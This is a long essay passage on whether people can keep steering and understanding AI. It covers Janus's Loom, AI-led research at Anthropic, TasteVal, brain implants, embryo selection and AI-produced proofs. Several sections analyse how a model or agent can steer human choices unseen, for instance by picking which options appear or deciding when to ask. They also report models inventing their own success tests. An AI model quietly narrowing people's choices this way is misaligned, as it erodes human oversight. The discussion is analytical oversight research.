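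Base models also lose track of long documents, know little about the present beyond what is in their prompt, and produce very different results from one attempt to the next. Developers treat these traits as faults, but Kees and Janus point out that correcting them all would produce an autonomous agent, which they feared. They also thought the faults could be useful. A model with no aims will follow any line of thought, and it can start afresh when a person is stuck. Wide variation helps someone who wants the best of fifty attempts, though it is bad in a product that must never give a terrible answer.

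They were wary even of oracles, which Aguirre accepts as tools if they do not act on their own. A good oracle has to aim at correct answers, keep track of sub-questions and have current information about the world, so building one means building most of an agent.

### A session in Loom

Janus started using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in 2020 and found that the model's first attempt was usually far worse than what it could produce after several retries. Janus then built Loom, an interface that generates several continuations at once, keeps them in a branching tree and lets the user go back to any point.

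Suppose a resident of the flooded town wants to find out what she would mind about living behind the barrier. She types, "Minutes of the flood committee, March 2041. The barrier has held for eleven winters, but". Loom produces five continuations. In one, the fishing boats have moved to another harbour. Another turns into a ghost story. She deletes the ghost story and extends the branch about the boats, but the next five continuations are all about harbour fees. So she goes back, adds "the school has" to her opening and generates again. After an hour she has a dozen branches, and notices that she keeps returning to the ones about who still lives on her street.

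At each step, Janus generates from fewer than five to about a hundred continuations, and usually branches again within a paragraph. Janus writes very little, perhaps half a sentence or a single word, and steers mostly by choosing among the continuations. The largest of the resulting trees ran to about 10,000 pages, with a longest branch of about 300. With practice, a user also learns how the model tends to respond. The resident, for example, might learn that a dull opening keeps the ghosts away.

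The minutes from 2041 are not a forecast, because a base model predicts what a document would say, and people write more about floods than about dry winters. The resident can use the session to discover what she cares about, but she would need the forecasting system to find out whether the boats are likely to leave. Knowing the subject also helps, because someone who knows nothing about harbours can't tell a sensible continuation from a silly one.

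The evidence that the method works is thin. Janus reported that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of language models. For example, Janus wrote in 2020 about getting models to reason in writing before they answer, two years before most people recognised its value. This is one enthusiast's account, and nobody compared Janus with a similar researcher who worked without Loom.

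### Is the human the only one steering?

Kees and Janus argue that the method is useful and also leaves the person in control, because "the human is the only one steering". A simulator has no preferences of its own, so only the person's preferences act on the text, whereas an agent's preferences push its reasoning in ways its user can't see.

A reader who liked the proposal argued in the discussion below it that the model also steers inside every continuation, and that the claim is false without added conditions.

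A rough calculation supports the reader. Picking one of n continuations conveys at most log₂(n) bits of information, or about 2.3 bits when there are five. The resident contributes less if her choices are predictable, and nothing if she always takes the first. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a hundred-word paragraph would contain about 500 bits, and the resident supplied less than half a per cent of them. The rest came from the model's probabilities and the random draws.

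However, bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much the choice matters. A council that votes on Plans A, B and C contributes at most 1.6 bits, but its vote decides which plan is chosen. Small choices also add up. Choosing one of five options thirty times in a row selects one path out of about 9 × 10²⁰, which is why Janus could feel able to take the text anywhere without writing a word.

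More seriously, the model determines what the five continuations are. Moving the whole neighbourhood together might come up in only one continuation in a hundred.

| Continuations shown | Most the person can contribute (bits) | Chance that the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 18% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 63% |

Generating a hundred continuations instead of five would require twenty times as much reading for less than three times as many bits, and the idea would still fail to appear more than a third of the time. If the model never produces the idea, the resident can't choose it. She can introduce it herself by typing "What if we all moved together?", but only if she has already thought of it.

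A model can also slant all five continuations without having any goals. If most of the documents about sea barriers in its training data were written by people who wanted to build them, most of the committees in its continuations will be pleased with their barriers. The characters in the text can also have goals. A base model that continues a speech by a barrier salesman will write persuasively, because it imitates how salesmen talk.

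Another commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. Someone replied that the pair might end up with goals that neither had at the start, without any visible struggle between person and machine. Kees and Janus accept some of this, writing that people might build systems in which the direction doesn't come from the human, partly because the relevant ideas about agency are still informal.

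A weaker claim seems defensible, which is that the person may be the only one in the session with a purpose. Whether that makes the result hers depends on tests of authorship that counting bits can't provide. In practice, though, it matters whether the continuations vary. Kees and Janus complain that models trained further on human feedback tend to answer in the same way each time. If all five continuations say the same thing in different words, she chooses only the wording.

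### Three ways to fail

Kees and Janus write that the simplest way for their proposal to fail is by not speeding up alignment research by much. They call much of their evidence anecdotal, and worry that people might spend their time building tools nobody needs.

Several commenters pressed a related point using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a fraction h of the work has to go at human speed and the machine does the rest k times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

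1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If the person's reading and choosing take a fifth of the original time and the model does everything else ten times faster, the job goes 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would make it only five times faster, a limit that agents avoid by leaving the person out. One commenter expected a much smaller gain, and would have been very surprised if the method made research even 50% faster.

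This leads to the failure that matters most for goal-setting, which is that efforts to make a tool more useful tend to give it more agency. Kees and Janus compare it to designing a missile. An engineer can improve the missile's shape and aiming system but can't predict every gust of wind, which limits its accuracy. Adding a computer that steers towards the target overcomes that limit. The missile is then much more useful, but the computer makes some of the decisions. The same step is tempting with Loom. Each time the resident picks a branch, she creates an example of her judgement. A developer could train a model on those examples to pick branches for her, which would save her a lot of reading.

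They worried most about a third possibility, that researchers who make AI more capable would use the same tools and benefit just as much. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations, keeping some of the work private and abandoning it if the risk grew too large. They also saw that the better the tools worked, the less effective these barriers would probably be.

### What happened to centaurs

Chess players tried working with machines long before this, and called the partnerships centaurs. A year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. They ran several engines, compared their suggestions and knew which positions needed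 deeper analysis. Kasparov later concluded that a good way of working together had mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine.

Engines have improved a lot since then, and a person who overrules a top engine today is usually making a mistake. The best remaining test of whether people still add anything is correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think about each move. Almost all games at the highest level now end in draws. This suggests people rarely add enough to win, although a small contribution would be hard to detect when hardly anyone wins. The draws also fit the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which adding a person to a stronger AI made results worse on average.

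The chess example applies to how a town models consequences, but not to how it chooses goals. Cramton and Stephen helped their engines find winning moves, and once engines could do that alone, the two had little left to contribute. The rules of chess had already set the goal, and even a stronger engine could not have determined whether a weekend of chess was worth missing a wedding for.

### Models that choose their own experiments

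AI developers mostly took the path that Kees and Janus had warned about. Models became agents that carry out long tasks, and AI companies use them to build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that an AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions than one that collaborates, and that these can include the direction of the research.

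Findings from METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, suggest that people still do a good deal of the steering. METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. Most of AI's contribution comes from helping researchers. The systems can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

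People can no longer safely assume that they make the decisions themselves better than models do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing a model's training data. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, so programming skill didn't count. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard. Everyone had at most 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

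Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model with that advantage would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert all 40. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly for the expert's time. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has risen more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

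Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the study has no centaurs. A person working with Opus 5.5 might have beaten both the experts and the model, or might have slowed the model down. The transcripts suggest that a human partner could have helped check whether improvements were real. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, though a developer could probably train this weakness away. The experts don't seem to have been more original than the models, since neither group's official submissions contained a component that was new to the literature.

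The experiment also didn't test choosing which problems are worth solving. The researchers had decided what each problem's score would measure. For four of the problems, they made a second version that hid how the score worked. On these versions, an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. However, the experts had been able to see the score, and four problems are too few to rule out chance. In almost every run, the model worked towards a test of success it had made up. The town would be in a similar position if it asked only for "a good flood plan" and let the system work out what good meant.

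Models did worse at judging which research to pursue. For a test called TASTE, Anthropic's alignment researchers had experts score model-written proposals for AI safety research, and kept pairs of proposals on which the experts largely agreed. The best model picked the proposal the experts preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right.

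### What is left of the method

Steering every paragraph is no longer practical for most work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Reading five versions of it all, as in Loom, would take two and a half working weeks for each week of output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

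Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring the agents and building tools to see what they are doing. When hiring, managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise. These employees are probably the largest group of people who steer language models for a living, but they steer much less closely than Janus did, mostly setting a task and examining the result.

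One closer descendant of Loom is Pantheon, which Kees and a collaborator released in 2024. A person writes down a train of thought, and simulated characters respond with questions and comments. Because the person does the writing, the model has less influence over where the text goes. Anyone can also ask an ordinary chatbot for five different continuations. These will probably resemble one another more than a base model's would, but companies now release few of their strongest models in base form.

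One benefit of the original method doesn't depend on the model being weak. Janus found that seeing many continuations together made each one less affecting, because it was obviously one possibility among many. A resident who reads a single fluent account of life behind the barrier may assume it describes what will happen. If she reads five, she has to ask what she likes about the one she prefers. That helps her find out what she wants, even if the system could write a better account than any of the five.

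The town could therefore save this kind of steering for the steps where its goals are in question. An agent that works out the details of Plan D might take thousands of steps, and residents needn't see how it compares drainage pipes. They would want to choose between sites themselves, because the choice of site determines whether the school moves too. If the agent stopped at five such points and offered three real alternatives at each, residents would contribute up to about eight bits of information, compared with one bit for approving or rejecting the finished plan.

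But an agent that decides when to stop and ask has the same power as a model that chooses the five continuations. It might treat the choice of site as a drainage question and never ask the residents. Residents can write some of the stopping rules themselves, such as one requiring the agent to ask before any change that would separate households. They can also read a random sample of the steps it took without asking. If they find one they would have wanted to decide, they can add a rule for it and have the agent go back to that step.

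## Cognitive enhancement: changing the brain itself

Software, lessons and stopping rules are all limited by what a resident's brain can manage in an evening. Cognitive enhancement tries to raise that limit. A drug could take effect before tonight's council meeting, whereas most genetic methods would help only people not yet born. The delay therefore matters as much as the size of the gain.

### Drugs and stimulation

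Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and some healthy people take it to study or work. It raises levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals in the brain. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites a meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues that found a gain of 1.4 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 92% of others. But *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* points out that the same meta-analysis found some benefit to memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function, which includes planning and self-control.

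Later estimates are much smaller. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults and found an average gain of 0.21 standard deviations from methylphenidate and 0.12 from modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders. On a scale like IQ, where the standard deviation is 15 points, these gains would be about three points and two points.

According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, methylphenidate and amphetamine improve learning mainly on tests taken some time after studying. A resident who took a pill while reading the flood plans might therefore remember them better at the vote, but she would be no more likely to notice a missing plan. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* adds that the benefits often appear only on certain tasks, at certain doses and in some people. When that paper came out in 2014, nobody had studied what years of use do to healthy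 people. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that the drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

Electrical stimulation has a weaker record. The usual method passes a faint current between electrodes on the scalp. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people. They ran 59 analyses of different mental abilities and found no significant effect in any, though repeated sessions may do more.

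Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, dismisses most such methods as "weaksauce" in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants people who can solve problems that no one alive can solve. He suspects that magnetic stimulation, for example, might remove obstacles that keep people from thinking at their best, but would not raise their peak ability. A council setting goals for AI systems would still benefit if its members thought at their best more often.

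### Implants and the ten-bit limit

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into commands, and some also send signals back. Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink in 2016 to build these interfaces. The first person to receive its implant, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thinking, as Ashlee Vance describes in *The Merge*. In the long term, Musk wants people to keep up with AI by joining with it. He believes the obstacle is bandwidth, because fingers enter information too slowly.

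Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a trial called LINK (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). LINK is a pivotal trial, the late stage that can support an application to sell a device. Its participants will be people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses them. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, adds that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far, that the company did not give the trial's size or length, and that the implant remains investigational. A healthy councillor who wanted an implant would have to wait for years, and the evidence would concern helping paralysed people to communicate rather than helping her to think.

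Fingers may not be what slows people down. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and Shannon estimated that each character carries about one bit. To exclude finger speed, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second, close to the typist's rate although he was only looking.

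Interfaces are still slower than this. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured a device that needs no surgery. The other figures below come from Zheng and Meister. The rate for decoded speech comes from applying their typing formula to the 62 words a minute they report.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with the Brainfingers device | 0.3–0.5 |
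| Intended handwriting, read by an implant | 1.5 |
| Intended speech, read by an implant | about 5 |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Speech, measured across 17 languages | 39 |

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he had, and suggest he could use a telephone instead.

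The figure is rough. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second for listening to English, using the same method as for typing, and 39 for speech, using a different one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the estimate contested. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei described the findings on conscious tasks as "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious activity such as walking could give much higher rates. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out that the brain forms plans faster than the body carries them out. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from better interfaces, which may transmit a decision sooner without helping anyone reach it sooner.

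The exact rate hardly matters to a council. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a resident could convey her choice among four flood plans, which is two bits, in a fifth of a second. She takes months to choose because she has to work out what she wants. Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes brain implants, jokes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a single bit. Angle has a commercial interest in faster interfaces, and he defends them mainly by arguing that people want to see, move and play for themselves. That is a good reason to give a paralysed person an interface, but it barely supports the theory that limited bandwidth is what keeps people from following AI.

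Faster input might help more, because residents have a lot to read. A 120,000-word technical report takes eight hours to read at 250 words a minute. An implant that doubled a resident's reading speed would save her four hours, but she would still have to connect what she read with what she already knew. Nobody has built such an implant. Software can already summarize the report, though the summary might omit the parts about her neighbourhood.

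Implants also touch very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph, a company that wants to avoid surgery, sends ultrasound through the skull to track blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. In June 2026 it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Reading thoughts from blood flow is much harder. Zhang's *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (2026) explains that the flow lags behind the neurons by one to two seconds. Researchers also don't yet know whether long exposure to the ultrasound is safe. Systems that both read and stimulate the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

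Benson-Tilsen also doubts that a computer wired to a brain would make anyone much better at hard problems, but his reason is that no programmer knows what the computer should do with the signals. He thinks it more promising to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the neurons learn to use the new wires. He guesses that connecting parts of one brain would need more than a million connections to have a major effect. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Joining two brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, but it isn't clear that two people joined would think much better than two people talking.

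### Choosing embryos and editing genes

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos and must decide which to implant. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and combine the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as IQ. Choosing the embryo with the highest score gives an expected gain of

gain = Eₙ × r × σ / √2

compared with choosing at random. Here σ is the standard deviation of IQ, 15 points, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. Eₙ is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The division by √2 is there because embryos with the same parents differ less than strangers do.

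Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ, so r is √0.12, or about 0.35. With ten embryos, Eₙ is 1.54 and the expected gain is about 5.7 points. Five embryos would give 4.3 points and a hundred would give 9.2, so collecting many more soon stops being worthwhile. The real gain is probably smaller, because part of what the score predicts comes from the homes that parents with those genes provide, which siblings share. The chosen embryo may also fail to implant. Since the score leaves most of the variation unexplained, the chosen child could easily turn out less able than a rejected sibling would have been.

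Picking the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 population standard deviations, but Benson-Tilsen hopes to raise it by ten. At a correlation with IQ of one third, which he has rounded down, that would add more than 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or about 50 points. Laboratories might do this by editing many variants in stem cells, assembling the best chromosomes from different cells, or putting cells through several rounds of selection before making an embryo. He estimates that the last method would very roughly cost $100,000 and take a few months per genome, if scientists first learn to produce the necessary cell divisions in the laboratory.

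The main obstacle is that an embryo also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to determine which genes are active, and nobody fully understands how to produce them in a laboratory-made cell. I would also be wary of the 50-point estimate, partly because researchers fitted the genetic score to ordinary people, and a genome ten standard deviations from the average is far outside that range.

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations. The editing tools would have to reach many cells and can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes had their effect in childhood.

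Embryo selection would take a long time to help, even if everything works. A child whose parents choose an embryo early in 2027 will turn 18 in late 2045. One reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimated that it would take 20 to 25 years before such a person could do research. The town will have decided whether to build its barrier long before then.

Brain emulation might take longer still. Scientists would scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, where they could run it faster and try out improvements. Researchers know something about what neurons do within a second, but much less about the slower processes that thinking also depends on. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey cited a prediction market that gave a 48% chance of emulation by 2039, and another replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events because traders prefer bets that pay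 out soon. Partial success could also help people build the kind of AI that emulation is meant to keep up with.

### The case for cleverer people and a halt

Enthusiasts have to explain why evolution hasn't already made people more intelligent if greater intelligence is so useful. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg addressed this question in 2009, and Benson-Tilsen gives much the same replies. A brain that used more energy could have caused an ancestor to starve in a bad winter, but today its owner could eat a little more. People also want things other than having as many descendants as possible, which is what evolution selects for. These replies help to sort the proposals, because evolution would probably have found any simple chemical change that had no drawbacks for our ancestors.

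A second argument, the reversal test, comes from Bostrom and Toby Ord. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) applies it to the danger from advanced AI. He asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and answers no. He then argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising it would probably help, though he adds that this is not really a proof. His answer to the first question is the doubtful step, because less intelligent people might have taken another century to build dangerous AI.

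His argument about problems that allow only one attempt seems stronger to me. People can usually improve a product by watching it fail, but when a failure would leave nobody able to try again, they need to foresee it. That takes ideas, and coming up with ideas takes brainpower. A flood barrier is a mild example, since the town can't build three and keep the best.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a first failure with superintelligent AI fatal and call for an immediate halt to its development. Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky sees enhancement as perhaps the main way out once a halt has given people more time. Much more intelligent humans would then work out how to align superintelligent AI before anyone built it. Enhanced children would grow up too late without a halt, but as Benson-Tilsen points out, a halt only helps if people also have a way to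 solve the problem, whether enhancement or some other plan.

In the survey, Benson-Tilsen therefore wants many people whose abilities lie seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, he says that smaller gains would be "fantastic" too, but that the hard part is finding any method that really raises general intelligence. He says such a method could probably be made to produce large gains.

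Some people with enhanced intelligence would presumably go to work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen has written a second essay on how enhancement might increase the danger from AI. In his first, he replies that a society which sends its ablest people to build something lethal has a deeper fault, and that correcting it will also need more brainpower. But the engineers might build it before anyone corrects that fault. He also hopes that abler researchers would see the danger sooner and stop. That is possible, but very able people already disagree about the danger.

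In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a reader objected that enhancement would clearly take much longer than developing superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen answered that there is quite a substantial chance of having enough time for genetic methods, and that implants or drugs that restore a childlike ability to learn could in theory arrive sooner. Unless AI development is halted, this looks optimistic. Even a large one-off gain in human ability would help for only a limited time while AI systems keep improving.

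### Risks, pressure and the remaining gap

The medical risks of stimulants and implants fall on the adults who use them. An adult can stop taking a stimulant, although some of these drugs can be addictive, while an implant requires brain surgery. With genome editing, the risks fall on a child who never agreed to it and who may pass any mistake on to her own children. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents could also select for health, and he acknowledges that this route is the most politically contentious.

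People may also feel pressure to accept an enhancement they don't want. If half of a town council takes a pill before a budget meeting, the others may feel they have to take it too. A town that hires officials partly for their stamina could create the same pressure without ordering anyone to take the pill. Parents could feel similar pressure once their neighbours began selecting embryos. Rich families would probably get enhancements first, which matters for public decisions too, though Benson-Tilsen argues that widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain a dangerous few.

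Even if the enhancement is safe, free and voluntary, the person may still be far behind the AI. Natural talent and decades of practice had given the four grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero about as large an advantage over ordinary players as anyone could hope for from a treatment, but they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. A resident with 50 extra IQ points might understand an explanation of slow storms that her neighbours can't follow, and still have no way to check ten thousand plans.

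Intelligence also can't make up for missing facts. If a resident sees only the net-benefit column, thinking faster may just lead them to choose Plan B sooner.

### Whose values does the enhanced person have?

An assistant that helps a resident think can influence her by choosing an example or leaving out a branch of the argument. Enhancement is attractive because she does more of the thinking herself and doesn't need an adviser to lead her through the argument. The forecasts still come from the AI system, so its summary can mislead her.

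But the treatment might change what she wants. Dopamine affects how rewarding things feel and how much effort seems worthwhile, so a drug that raises it could make an ambitious plan look more attractive without teaching her anything about the plan. She might not notice, since a new enthusiasm can feel much like a new insight. With a pill, she can write down her ranking of the plans before and after taking it, then compare the two the next day, when it has worn off. After a permanent change she couldn't make that comparison, because she would be judging her new values with a brain that already has them.

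Benson-Tilsen thinks this kind of value drift is most likely in emulations. The deeper parts of the brain shape much of what people care about, and he thinks they would be harder to model accurately than the outer layers. Engineers would presumably fill the gaps with whatever made the simulation work. The emulation could then argue skilfully for things the original person never wanted.

Implants can let the adviser influence a resident's decisions again. An implant might detect a word she has considered and rejected, or a flash of relief at Plan B that she would disown a moment later. Jiang argues that such a signal counts as her expression only if she recognises and confirms it. Software that guesses the rest of her sentence makes the interface faster, but it also supplies more of the content, as the model does in Loom. Angle makes a similar complaint about AI copilots for robotic limbs,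 which complete the task but leave the user feeling like a passenger. If she used the implant to cast a council vote, the town should at least require her to confirm the vote in a separate step, even though she would lose some of the speed she had the operation for.

A child from a selected embryo has no earlier values to drift from, and her goals can be as much her own as anyone's, but they belong to her and not to the residents who argued about the barrier. Those residents will be old by the time she can vote, and if they leave the hard questions to her because she is cleverer, they will again be deferring, to a person rather than an AI system.

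## Whether human understanding can keep pace

Tools, lessons and treatments can help people understand more, but AI systems are improving too, so in the long run the growth rates matter more than any single gain. Suppose AI systems put 100 proposals to the flooded town in the first year, and the number doubles every year. The residents and their advisers can understand 80 proposals in the first year, and better tools and teaching raise that number by 10% each year.

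| Year | Proposals | Proposals people can understand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 200 | 88 | 44% |
| 3 | 400 | 97 | 24% |
| 4 | 800 | 106 | 13% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 117 | 7% |

The share of proposals that people understand falls by 45% a year, because their capacity grows by 10% a year while the number of proposals doubles. In year five people understand more proposals than in any earlier year, but they have understood only about 490 of the 3,100 they have received since the start.

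A one-off improvement only postpones this. If a new method multiplies capacity by k, the number of proposals catches up after log₂(k) doublings, which is one doubling if capacity doubles and about 3.3 if it rises tenfold. In the town, a tenfold gain would last 3.3 years, or nearly four if capacity also kept growing by 10% a year. It would last ten months if proposals doubled every three months, as the leading models' efficiency in TasteVal has done. The trials of tutors, AI critics and drugs found gains far smaller than tenfold. To hold the town's share steady, capacity would have to double every year, as proposals do.

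### Where the model may be too gloomy

The town doesn't need to understand every proposal. It can leave the pump schedule to the system, and many proposals will be variations on one another. Suppose only 5% of proposals could do lasting harm or force a choice between things residents value. That is 80 proposals in year five, below the capacity of 117, but 160 in year six, when capacity is 129. Ignoring a fixed share of the proposals therefore works like a one-off gain.

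The town's understanding can keep pace only if the number of important choices stops growing with the number of proposals. This seems plausible for a town, which has one coast and one school and wouldn't have a thousand more things to decide if it received a thousand more flood plans. It is less plausible for a field of research, where answers tend to raise new questions. Somebody also has to pick out the important proposals, and if the AI system does this, it may treat the site of the new school as merely a drainage question.

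AI teaching might also improve as fast as the systems that make the proposals, but Amdahl's law limits the benefit because people still need time to think. If software eliminated all of the 20 hours an engineer needs for a proposal except the two she spends thinking, her capacity would rise tenfold but could rise no further. At two hours each, the 51,200 proposals of year ten would take about 60 people working full time, and the town would need twice as many people the year after.

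Better concepts might help more, since people can apply one idea about marshes to every plan that relies on them, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

People can also choose how quickly to consider an AI system's proposals. The council could consider ten flood plans a year even if the system can produce many more, and most of the others would still be available the following year. But a storm may arrive while the council waits, and a neighbouring town that approves its plans without reading them may attract the employers that both towns want.

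### Mathematics after the October release

The supply of new mathematics jumped on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of the computing that an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription provides. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and corrected fourteen.

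About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The computer does not check whether the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a mismatch. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A straightforward two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

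An expert would notice that at a glance, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and the post gives no reason to expect errors, but readers have to understand a lot to know what the computer has verified.

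AI is making it much faster to check proofs. In September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checkable code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. In the same weeks, Axiom's work on a proof about the finite simple groups, so long that no human had ever fully understood it, turned up 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

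Human understanding has not sped up in the same way. In August OpenAI released a proof about quantum games, in which players who share entangled particles try to win many copies of a game at once. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every copy falls at least at a certain slow rate as the number of copies grows, and he had hoped to prove a much faster rate himself. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct and can see that it starts where his own left off. Few people could have been better prepared to read it, but he still expected to need time to digest it, and he found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

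In November, the mathematician Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released the proof as a short explanatory note and a Lean formalisation, reportedly of about 17 million lines. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the code, and might still not know why the hypothesis is true. The code alone would leave the result verified but not understood, so anyone who wants the reasons will have to start from the note.

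People can still catch up with a proof they care about enough. The October release included a weaker theorem, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. Thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the 199-page proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. It probably helped that the paper's main contribution, as Leech and colleagues describe it, was to make two existing methods work together. The problem's fame must have helped too, and most of the other 371 won't attract as many experts.

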